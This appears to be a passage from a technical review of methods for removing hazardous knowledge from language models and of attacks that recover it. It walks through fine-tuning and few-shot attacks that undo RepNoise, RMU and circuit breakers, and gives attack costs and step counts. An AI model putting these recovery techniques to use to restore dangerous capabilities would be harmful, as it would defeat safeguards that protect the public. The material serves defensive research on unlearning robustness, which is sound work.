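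The defended model lost no more than about two points on general benchmarks, but it fully answered only 71% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 88%.

A low harmfulness score can also mean that the model has broken down. At learning rates of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵, the defended Llama model scored 0.00 but wrote disfluent text, while the undefended model scored 0.72 and 0.77. Defended models from the Qwen family often broke down too. After 500 steps of attack, one of them answered a question about stealing corn from the roadside with muddled sentences about corn. This breakdown offers some protection because an attacker has no use for such a model, but it resembles the effect of defenses that make a model collapse under attack and does not show that the harmful information was gone.

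A test on the base version of Llama-2-7b, which has had no safety training, is harder to reconcile with removal. RepNoise lowered the model's initial harmfulness from 0.58 to 0.08, but fine-tuning on 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate raised it to 0.63. If RepNoise worked mainly by erasing harmful content, its effect should depend less on whether the model had already learned to refuse.

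### Evidence from freezing layers

Rosati and colleagues attribute the protection to RepNoise changing harmful representations throughout the network's layers. They tested this by freezing some of the 32 layers while applying the defense, and then attacking the model.

| Layers frozen during defense | 1,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples, 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
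| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Freezing layers 0 to 10 removed the protection entirely, and freezing the middle layers removed much of it in two of the three attacks. Li and colleagues conclude from this in their survey that eliminating harmful information has to begin in the lower layers.

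The result for the early layers is consistent across the attacks and shows that RepNoise needs to change them, but not what the change does. Altering an early layer affects every activation after it, so the same pattern could appear if RepNoise blocked the route to harmful knowledge stored in later layers, or made the early layers harder to retrain. The smaller differences may also be partly due to chance. In the longer attack, freezing the last layer alone gave 0.67, while freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the last layer, gave 0.13. Depth cannot easily explain that difference, and RepNoise's results vary a great deal between random seeds.

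### What the harmfulness probe measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Rosati and colleagues ran 15,000 BeaverTails examples, half of them unsafe, through each model and averaged the activations at each layer. They trained a probe on 80% of the examples to tell harmful from harmless, then tested it on the rest. The probe was significantly less accurate on a RepNoise model than on the undefended model or the one trained with adversarial loss. The researchers took this as evidence that only RepNoise had removed information about harmfulness.

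But the probed model used β = 4, while the good results in the main experiments came from β = 0.001. When the team repeated the test at 0.001, the probe's average accuracy fell by only 0.003, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). In their comparison of settings, a model with β = 4 failed the heaviest attack with a score of 0.65. Clear information loss therefore did not accompany good protection. It is also unclear which term was responsible for these differences, because β multiplies the ascent term in the paper's equation but the noise term in its pseudocode.

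A more basic problem with using this probe as evidence of removal is that recognizing harmful text is a different ability from producing it. A model could know that a question about nerve agents is dangerous without knowing any of the chemistry, and it needs to recognize the danger in order to refuse. An ideally immunized model might therefore score perfectly on the probe. A model that could no longer tell harmful text from harmless might still write out a dangerous protocol.

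In the experiments, harmful fine-tuning made the undefended model far more harmful without raising the probe's accuracy. Rosati and colleagues infer that the attack uses information already in the model. This is plausible, but it also means that the probe's accuracy does not predict what the model will do. Cao and colleagues' frozen classifier had the same limitation. It would be more relevant to probe the activations for the harmful answer itself.

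### Stronger attacks and shifted data

The paper reports several attacks that defeat RepNoise. One used 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and brought harmfulness to 0.74. After this attack, the model assigned harmful answers about the same probabilities as an undefended model does after an attack. Some attacks that went through 10,000 examples twice, at learning rates of 8 × 10⁻⁵ or above, also succeeded.

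The defense is also fragile to train. All of these scores come from the heaviest attack in the main experiments:

- Doubling the defender's learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ raised the score from 0.12 to 0.74.
- Defending for two passes through the data instead of one raised it to 0.78.
- Changing β from 0.001 to 0.01 gave 0.38, and changing it to 0.0001 gave 0.75.
- Changing the random seed from 42 to 7 gave 0.75. For a third seed, the text describes a successful defense and the table lists 0.77.

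The method can still be useful despite its fragility, because a defender can train many versions and release the one that resists attacks best. But the fragility makes the main results hard to interpret, since they come from a single seed and from settings chosen by a search over hundreds of combinations. Training on more data strengthened the defense. Under the same attack, a defense trained on 1,000 pairs scored 0.73 and one trained on 2,500 scored 0.68, while one trained on 5,000 withstood the attack.

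Changing the attacker's data was more damaging. HEx-PHI is another set of harmful questions, similar to BeaverTails in subject but different in source and format. Rosati and colleagues attacked the defended model with 100 HEx-PHI questions for 25 passes at a batch size of 64, or only about 50 steps. Harmfulness reached 0.74, compared with 0.06 for the same attack with 100 BeaverTails questions. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI questions to the defense data lowered the score for the HEx-PHI attack to 0.01.

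Fifty steps on 100 examples would hardly be enough to teach a model to answer harmful questions in general, so the ability must largely have survived. RepNoise had blocked its recovery only for text resembling RepNoise's own training data. The defense also failed to transfer from question answering to toxic text. A model defended with BeaverTails scored 0.63 after the weakest toxicity attack, worse than the undefended model's 0.40.

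Other attacks need no harmful examples. One trains the model on ten examples of an absolutely obedient assistant. This raised the undefended model's harmfulness from 1.0 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, and a RepNoise model's from 1.0 to 3.4. The paper counts this as a successful defense, which seems generous. After fine-tuning on 52,000 ordinary instructions, the RepNoise model was the more harmful of the two, at 2.1 against 1.7.

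### RMU and representation rerouting

Two other methods from 2024 also act on activations, in a simpler way. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced the WMDP-Bio test. RMU picks one layer and pushes its activations on hazardous text toward a fixed random vector. If h(x) is the activation on text x, h₀(x) the original model's activation, u the random direction and c its length, the loss is

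L = E‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α E‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

The first term moves the activations on all hazardous text to the same point, and the second keeps activations on other text where they were. RMU changes only three layers. On Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, it reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. General knowledge, measured by the MMLU benchmark, fell by only one point, although the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology.

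The team then trained linear probes to pick the correct answer to a hazardous question from the activations, which comes much closer to testing the capability than a harmfulness probe does. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. But the team concedes that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes so few layers. The layers above them keep their original weights but receive scrambled input, so a probe there may find nothing even if those weights still store the facts.

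*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) reports that RMU is highly sensitive to keywords and, once it detects a hazardous concept, distorts the activations for every later token in the prompt. This mechanism can prevent the model from using hazardous knowledge while leaving most of that knowledge intact.

Representation rerouting is the work of Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They found that RMU's random target takes a lot of tuning and isn't necessary. Their loss compares the new activation on a harmful response with the original one:

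L_reroute = max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x)))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns each harmful activation until it is perpendicular to its original direction. A second term keeps harmless activations in place, and its weight grows during training while the weight of the rerouting term falls. For models that already refuse harmful requests, Zou and colleagues found it practical to train on harmful responses without the requests that prompted them, so that the rerouting acts once an attacker has got past the refusal.

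Rerouting was meant to stop a model partway through a harmful answer. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it cut average compliance with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8% across a range of attacks that manipulated prompts or activations but did not retrain the weights. Activations that rerouting makes perpendicular to the originals can still carry just as much information. For example, if rerouting turned every harmful activation in the same way, one linear map could turn them all back. In later tests by Rosati and colleagues, fine-tuning restored hazardous biology knowledge to models protected by RepNoise, RMU or rerouting, within about 40 steps at all but the lowest learning rate.

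Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, argue that moving every activation to one point is more drastic than necessary. Suppose a model should forget that someone's father was a florist and mother a game developer. If RMU fully succeeds, later layers see the same thing for both parents and have to answer alike. The alternative, PINT, lets the activations differ as long as they do not help predict the next token. It minimizes the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence that is zero exactly when two quantities are independent. With Z for the final-layer activations and Y for the next token, they prove that

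EM − EM_guess ≤ C √HSIC(Z, Y)

where EM is the share of forgotten tokens that the model still predicts correctly, EM_guess is the share it would get right against tokens drawn at random from the same text, and C reflects how complicated the predictions are as a function of the activations. They also prove that whenever RMU's forget loss is small (computed on the same activations), HSIC is small too, so a full collapse is one extreme way to reach independence.

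PINT targets the link between activations and answers, which is closer to the harm than the information activations carry about the input. Across eight benchmarks, it gave the best average trade-off between forgetting and general performance. One benchmark adds random noise to some training examples and checks whether the model's gradients still correlate with that noise after unlearning. PINT was the only method that made this correlation undetectable while keeping performance near its original level. The bound applies only to what the current model predicts from its final layer, so it does not limit what the weights could produce after further training.

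## Testing whether unlearned facts are still in the weights

Researchers have to retrain a model themselves to find out what an attacker could recover through further training. Retraining on the removed facts is a poor test, because a model that then answers correctly may have learned them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem in their held-out recovery test by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and asking it about others.

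### The held-out recovery test

The test requires a set of facts that are no help in guessing one another. It has four steps:

1. Divide the facts at random into an accessible set T and a held-out set V.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T alone.
4. Test it on V.

If unlearning only taught the model to withhold answers on a subject, practice at answering T should weaken that habit for V as well. As in the example of the 100 birthdays, correct answers beyond what guessing would give must then come from the weights. Deeb and Roger define the best unlearning method U\* as the one that keeps accuracy on V lowest under the strongest attack:

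U\* = argmin_U max_Attack E[Accuracy_V(Attack_T(U(θ)))]

The expectation E averages over random ways of splitting the facts. Nobody can try every attack, so the experiments used ordinary fine-tuning at six learning rates, for six passes through T, and kept the best score.

They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, with four datasets:

- Years asks when major events of the 20th century happened, such as Juan Carlos I becoming king of Spain.
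- MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, supplied ten categories of questions with little in common. Four formed T and one formed V, and the other five served to check that unlearning had spared other knowledge.
- WMDP-Deduped keeps 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. The researchers removed questions that test a skill and questions that resemble one another.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth. The model could not know these, so the researchers first taught them by fine-tuning.

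Each run used 628 facts for T and 157 for V. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used four-option multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass by suppressing only one wording.

The researchers tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the target facts with ordinary training on text the model should retain. RMU scrambles activations on the target text. The third method, random incorrect answer, trains the model on sentences that state each wrong option as fact. For the main results, they set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%.

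### Recovery of knowledge from pretraining

Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method.

This figure slightly overstates how much came back, because a model that guesses among four options still scores 25%. Suppose the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one recovers to 70.4%. The recovery rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has regained about 83% of the original's accuracy above guessing.

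The need to preserve other knowledge does not explain the result. On Years, the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge dropped to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the dates. Retraining often succeeded even when they left out the training on retained text. They also attacked a model protected by RepNoise and, after a wider search over learning rates, reached the same accuracy on held-out facts as they did by fine-tuning the original model.

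These three datasets lack a never-trained baseline, meaning a comparable model that never learned the facts, so some of the recovered accuracy could come from clues in the questions. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found such a clue in WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which their attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other seven questions. But such clues are unlikely to bring a model almost level with one that knows the answers, and Years offers few of them. Its options for Juan Carlos I, for example, were 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978.

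### The birthday exception

In the first version of the paper (2024), retraining recovered the random birthdays too. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates and reran the experiments. In the February 2025 revision, the recovery rate for birthdays is below 35% after gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, but still high after RMU.

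A rate below 35% is close to what complete removal would produce, because even a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of at least 25%. The never-trained baseline for this dataset had a best accuracy of 31.2% on V after training on T.

Another of their experiments makes it less likely that the attack was too weak to find the birthdays. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half. The birthdays had to still be in the model because the weights that stored them had not changed. They also trained the model to keep answering questions about other invented people, so that the hiding would be selective. Accuracy on the target birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Retraining on T raised accuracy on the held-out target birthdays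 to 83%. So the attack can recover birthdays that are hidden but not removed, at least when unlearning hides them in this way.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. If so, removal may be feasible for facts that a developer added recently and briefly, and much harder for facts that the model met in many documents throughout pretraining. Hazardous biology mostly belongs to the second group. (For the first group, a developer who kept the earlier version of the model can just go back to it.)

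However, the exception rests on one dataset. The birthdays were learned at a different stage of training from the other facts, but they are also arbitrary and unconnected to anything else the model knows. An experiment that mixed invented birthdays into pretraining could separate the two explanations. Until then, results on benchmarks that insert facts by fine-tuning call for caution. One such benchmark, TOFU, uses fictitious authors and may make unlearning methods look more robust than they would be on real hazardous knowledge.

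### What a failed recovery can show

Recovering independent facts is strong evidence that the weights contained them. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the attacker may have chosen the wrong learning rate, training format or method.

The way a model hides facts also matters. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the network, so that retraining on T would recover the facts in T but leave those in V hidden. Their experiment with frozen layers tested a moderately selective form of hiding, but not this extreme one.

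Optimization obstruction can also produce a false pass. If a defense makes every attempt at fine-tuning diverge, the model never learns to answer T, and its score on V stays low even though all the facts are still in the weights. A researcher should therefore check that the attacked model has learned T normally before interpreting its score on V.

The test also doesn't extend easily to skills such as programming. It relies on items that are independent of each other, as birthdays are, whereas practice on some coding problems helps with others.

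### What activation patching adds

Activation patching can show where in the network unlearning takes effect. Researchers copy activations from one model into another partway through a computation, then see how the output changes.

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, applied this to the MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that are thought to store most factual knowledge. The output of such a block is

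M = m W_V

The rows of the matrix W_V, called value vectors, can each encode a piece of knowledge. The coefficients m, which depend on the input, set how much each value vector contributes. Unlearning could change the value vectors, the coefficients, or the attention components that carry information between tokens.

The team unlearned ten well-known concepts from each of two models, Llama-2-7b-chat and OLMo-7B, using gradient difference and DPO, a preference-training method. They then restored one component at a time to its original state, in groups of five layers, and scored how far the model's outputs returned to the original model's, from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (complete recovery).

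Restoring the value vectors gave less than 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention states together gave over 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed how the model retrieves the knowledge but not the stored knowledge itself.

The near-zero result for value vectors is weak evidence by itself, because the model could not use intact knowledge while its retrieval was still broken. The last result is more informative. With retrieval restored, the model could produce nearly the original outputs from the value vectors it had after unlearning. But the restored coefficients came from the original model, which still contained the facts, and coefficients in the last layers largely determine the output. Some of the recovered information may therefore have come from those coefficients rather than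 from the unlearned model's weights.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, patch in the other direction, from the unlearned model into the original. If the original model can still produce the answer from the unlearned model's activations, the information has survived in them. For comparison, they do the same with a model that never trained on the facts. Let Δ_l be the average drop in the log-probability of the answer after patching layer l. The score for a fact is

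UDS = Σ_l Δ_l(never-trained) × clip(Δ_l(unlearned) / Δ_l(never-trained), 0, 1) ÷ Σ_l Δ_l(never-trained)

where clip limits the ratio to between 0 and 1, and the sums include only layers where the never-trained model causes a drop above 0.05. A score of 0 means that the activations still carry the fact, and 1 means that they carry no more than those of the never-trained model.

The researchers checked the score on 30 models trained on the target facts and 30 not trained on them. A boundary of 0.77 separated the two groups best. They then used other measures to choose the best configuration of each of eight unlearning methods. Only two scored above 0.77, while RMU scored 0.67 and gradient difference 0.52. One model trained to reply "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and every other type, so nearly all of the underlying knowledge was still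 in place despite its refusals.

These results come from TOFU. The models learned its facts by fine-tuning, which should make the facts easier to remove. A high score shows only that the original model's later layers could not use the activations. The weights might still store the facts, as with the failed probes on RMU.

### Recovery without the forgotten material

Attackers do not always need any of the removed facts. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied this with small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain from scratch. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, then tried to make it forget 500 atypical pictures of airplanes. A network trained without those pictures classifies about half of them correctly.

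Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on the forgotten pictures down to about the same level. After fine-tuning on only the remaining training pictures, the unlearned networks' accuracy on the forgotten ones jumped to nearly 100%, while the network trained from scratch without them stayed near 50% after the same fine-tuning. The extra accuracy must therefore have come from traces of the forgotten pictures in the weights. This never-trained baseline makes the result clearer than those of most language-model experiments. Fine-tuning on new pictures instead of the old training pictures had a somewhat weaker effect.

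The choice of atypical pictures mattered because even the network that had never seen the typical airplanes classified them almost perfectly, so forgetting and generalizing looked the same.

A few examples in the prompt can be enough to recover unlearned facts from a language model. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, unlearned biology facts from Llama-3.1-8B with NPO, a method that trains the model to make the target answers less likely. This reduced the average probability of a correct answer from 0.50 to 0.14. Placing five solved questions about other facts before each test question raised it to 0.51, practically the same as for the original model with the same examples. The attack changed no weights, so the knowledge must still have been in them after unlearning.

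Some reports that fine-tuning on unrelated data recovers unlearned facts are weaker evidence than they appear. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, describe attacks that use unrelated, safe data, but their experiments fine-tune on examples from the unlearned material. Fine-tuning on ten of these examples raised an RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology to 48%, compared with about 65% for the original model. This shows that RMU is fragile, but not that unrelated data can undo it.

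### Moving the weights further away

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for properties of the weights that predict which methods resist relearning. The more resistant methods moved the network further from its original weights, as measured by the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared changes). They also measured accuracy along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights. Accuracy collapsed partway for the more resistant methods but stayed high all the way for the less resistant ones, which suggests that training had not moved those networks out of the original region of good solutions.

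Two simple defenses against relearning move the model's weights away from their original values. Weight Distortion adds random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retained pictures to repair the damage. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retained pictures with an added term that rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning considerably better than earlier methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. TAR, which trains against simulated attackers, added no resistance in these experiments.

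However, distance can't be a general measure of removal, because rescaling can move a model's weights arbitrarily far without removing anything. The correlation holds for methods that weren't designed to exploit it. The experiments also involved individual pictures and small networks, so it is still unknown whether the approach can remove hazardous knowledge from a large language model without unacceptable drawbacks.

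### Collapse of irrelevant representations

Sondej and Yang argue instead that unlearned facts return because most unlearning damages general representations, which harmful and harmless text share. An attacker's data contains these representations too, even when it concerns other facts, so fine-tuning on it repairs them and makes the forgotten facts accessible again. In a small Llama model, the weight update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for unlearning Madrid as the capital of Spain, so most of the update was not specific to Paris.

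They also did 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attack. Unlearning achieved before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% survived, but fine-tuning usually reversed any later unlearning. They chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold for which the pattern held, so the threshold needs confirmation on other models.

Their method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), tries to keep the general part out of the update. For an MLP layer, the update is a sum of products of incoming activations and the gradients that training sends back to the layer's output. CIR changes both before multiplying them:

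1. Collect the activations and gradients for all the text to be unlearned.
2. Find their mean and their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Directions common to many texts are assumed to be irrelevant to any single fact.
3. Remove the mean and the top components, 24 for activations and 36 for gradients. For an activation a and component directions vᵢ, a′ = a − Σᵢ (a · vᵢ) vᵢ.
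4. Compute the weight update from what is left.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with a version of the held-out recovery test. They unlearned 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity facts, retrained the model on 80% of them for 100 passes, and tested it on the rest. They stopped CIR's unlearning once the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the rival methods a rise of up to 3%. After the retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best rival for biology and 30 times for cybersecurity.

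The multiples are misleadingly large because the competing methods' reductions were close to zero, and the evaluation used only a few dozen questions. But the facts came from pretraining, and the methods Deeb and Roger tested had failed on such facts, so this result is some of the best evidence that unlearning can make them hard to recover.

### RepSelect and the limits of selective unlearning

RepSelect, the successor to CIR, weakens the shared directions instead of deleting them:

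a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ)(a · vᵢ) vᵢ

Here λᵢ measures how prominent direction vᵢ is, and λ_min is the smallest of the 512 values used. The most prominent directions shrink almost to zero, while the least prominent is unchanged. Before computing the update, RepSelect also trains a temporary LoRA adapter to bring out the unwanted behavior so that the update can target it.

Sondej and colleagues tested it on three models and five datasets of pretrained knowledge or tendencies, retraining on held-out material for ten passes. In all 15 combinations, the drop in answer probability that remained after the attack was 4 to 40 times that of the best of five rivals. These are average probabilities per token for Llama-3.1-8B:

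| | Original model | After RepSelect | After RepSelect and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology answers | 0.160 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Responses encouraging animal abuse | 0.156 | 0.128 | 0.178 |

The biology facts mostly stayed suppressed, but the tendency recovered, as one would expect of a disposition, and after the attack it was stronger than in the original model before any attack. Sondej and colleagues point out that it was still 13% below the level that the same attack produces without unlearning, and that this difference compounds to about a thousandfold over a 50-token answer. However, that calculation concerns one exact answer, and an attacker would accept any of a large number of harmful answers.

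It is less clear whether RepSelect removes the biology facts or only makes them inaccessible. The researchers attribute its robustness to where it changes the weights. Within the directions they analyzed, the 50 most prominent contained 34% of the update from a fine-tuning attack on Llama and 33 to 41% of the updates from rival unlearning methods, but about 6% of RepSelect's update. This explains why ordinary fine-tuning would not undo RepSelect's change, but an edit that only blocked access to a fact could survive for the same reason.

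RepSelect was also tested against an attacker who knows the method and concentrates on the less prominent directions. This attack recovered even less, with a biology score of 0.023. But the attacker had to estimate those directions from the accessible facts. If RepSelect hides each fact along directions specific to that fact, the accessible facts reveal little about where to look for the others, which is the blind spot Deeb and Roger described.

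A baseline model that had never learned these biology facts would help here too. It would still predict many of the words in the answers, and might well give them a higher probability than 0.033. If so, RepSelect has made the correct answers less probable than they would be under a model that never learned the facts, and an attacker could compare several plausible answers and look for the one with an unusually low probability.

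## Models that never learned the harmful material

A developer who keeps the harmful material out of training has nothing to erase afterwards. The finished weights θ depend only on the documents the developer kept, D_kept, and on random choices such as the starting weights. By the data processing inequality, for any secret S,

I(S; θ) ≤ I(S; D_kept)

No such bound applies to edits of a finished model, because its weights already contain S. In real scientific fields, the right-hand side is rarely zero, since filters miss documents and harmless texts imply some of the hazardous facts. A filtered model is thus only the closest practical approximation to complete removal.

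### The never-trained model as a standard

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether an already trained model could match one that never learned the unwanted material by copying its behavior. They call the model being copied an oracle. In one experiment, they trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and trained its oracle on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until the two models' outputs barely differed. They also trained a model with random initial weights in the same way.

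All the models were then fine-tuned on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual student relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it, while the student with random starting weights learned it at close to the oracle's speed. The results were similar for models meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Since both students gave almost the same outputs before fine-tuning, the difference in speed must come from the formerly bilingual student's starting weights.

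An erasure method that only matches the never-trained model's answers has therefore not met the standard. The erased model must also relearn no faster under the same attack. (Even that would not prove removal, because rescaling can slow relearning without removing anything.)

### Deep Ignorance

The largest public test of filtering against fine-tuning on hazardous biology comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. Their filter has two stages:

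1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from the 24,453 documents in the training corpus that accompanies WMDP-Bio. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. About 92% of documents passed at this stage, which needs only a cheap text search.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and rejects those it scores as hazardous.

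The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strong-filter model, they removed every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. For the weak-filter model, they used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final phase, so the filter removed only 5.0% of that phase's documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

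Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model scores each answer without being shown the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On ordinary multiple choice, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models protected by representation rerouting. The filtered models showed no overall decline in general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension.

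The main attack fine-tuned the models on the WMDP-Bio corpus for two passes, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. O'Brien wrote in a forum post that scores can improve but stay well below those of the unfiltered model. Post-training defenses failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid rerouting but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged, as one would expect if they had little hazardous knowledge to uncover.

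The 10,000-step figure partly reflects what the corpus contains, because the attack made two passes over the same documents, which supply only about 150 million distinct tokens. The attack also used a single learning rate. With a different set-up, Rosati and colleagues brought the strong-filter model past 60% on WMDP-Bio in about 126 steps.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtering had kept particular facts from the models without impairing their general ability to read a scientific text and answer questions about it.

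Rerouting blocked this kind of use, and filtering combined with rerouting also resisted prompts containing example questions better than filtering alone did. But when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract, every defense failed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is more reassuring when an attacker needs a single fact than when they need help with a long project, where the model might combine dozens of documents.

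### The price of putting the material back

Compute is a small obstacle to attacking even filtered models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack takes about ten hours on one high-end GPU and costs around $50. That run did not bring the filtered model up to the unfiltered model's level, so $50 is not the price of full recovery, but an attacker could easily afford many such runs.

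Their own experiments did reach nearly full recovery, in models that predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences much as a language model predicts words. The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the omitted sequences. The filtered models caught up in predicting viral sequences within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. Fine-tuning the largest model cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size, partly because each token takes more computation in a larger model.

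These estimates exclude the work of finding the data. Viral sequences are mostly public, so this omission matters little for protein models. O'Brien and colleagues think data could be the main bottleneck for text models, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. They concede that nobody knows how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how well fine-tuning on it works. A less careful collection of papers might work nearly as well.

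### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Filtering depends on finding the harmful documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead train on all the data but steer the harmful part into weights that they later delete. Their method, SGTM (selective gradient masking), is a variant of an earlier technique called gradient routing. In each layer of a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology, then trained the model on English Wikipedia as follows:

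- On articles labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights update.
- On a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights are zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On the remaining articles, training proceeds normally.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method tolerates missed labels because, once the reserved weights handle most of a subject, unlabelled documents on that subject update those weights most strongly. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as one trained normally on English plus 965,000 Spanish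 tokens. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. Less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the remaining weights as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

On Wikipedia, the team measured how much biology text an attacker needed to bring each model up to the unfiltered model's performance on biology. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens. A model trained on data filtered only for biology needed 85 million, and one trained on data also filtered for medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed 92 million. A model trained with SGTM also needed 92 million, or 350 attacker steps. The corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker who needed 92 million had to supply about two-thirds as much biology text as the developer had withheld.

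Some of SGTM's resistance to relearning may come from its weaker general performance, since an ordinary model could reach the same loss on other subjects with about 5% less compute. When Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a less thoroughly trained filtered model that had the same general loss, the relearning curves converged in the later stages. Localization therefore resists relearning about as well as filtering here, and it tolerates labelling errors better.

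*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects. Its system, GRAM, has a shared core and a small add-on module for each sensitive capability, and a developer can switch each module on or off. For an open release, the developer could publish the core alone and keep the modules for vetted users. The developer can also let a module's training data update the core, which makes the model better at that capability but makes the capability harder to remove.

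Earlier work on gradient routing had stopped at models with 5 billion parameters, but *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses it in supervised fine-tuning of a model with 32 billion. The paper's experiments concern unwanted behavior learned late in training, so they provide little evidence about whether localization can contain hazardous scientific knowledge throughout pretraining.

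### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

In the experiment with the two students, the student with random starting weights kept the oracle's resistance, which suggests another approach. A developer has no oracle to copy, but can make a rough substitute by applying ordinary unlearning to the existing model. Lee and colleagues did this with three unlearning methods, then distilled each result into a new network of the same design, training it to reproduce the unlearned model's output probabilities without copying its weights.

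Distillation made all three methods more resistant to relearning. In some cases the student relearned at almost the same speed as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The student's robustness also depended on how well the original model had unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU model had 62% accuracy on the skills to be kept and 6.8% on those to be lost, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a model trained toward uniform guesses. The RMU model's student was also less robust than the other model's student.

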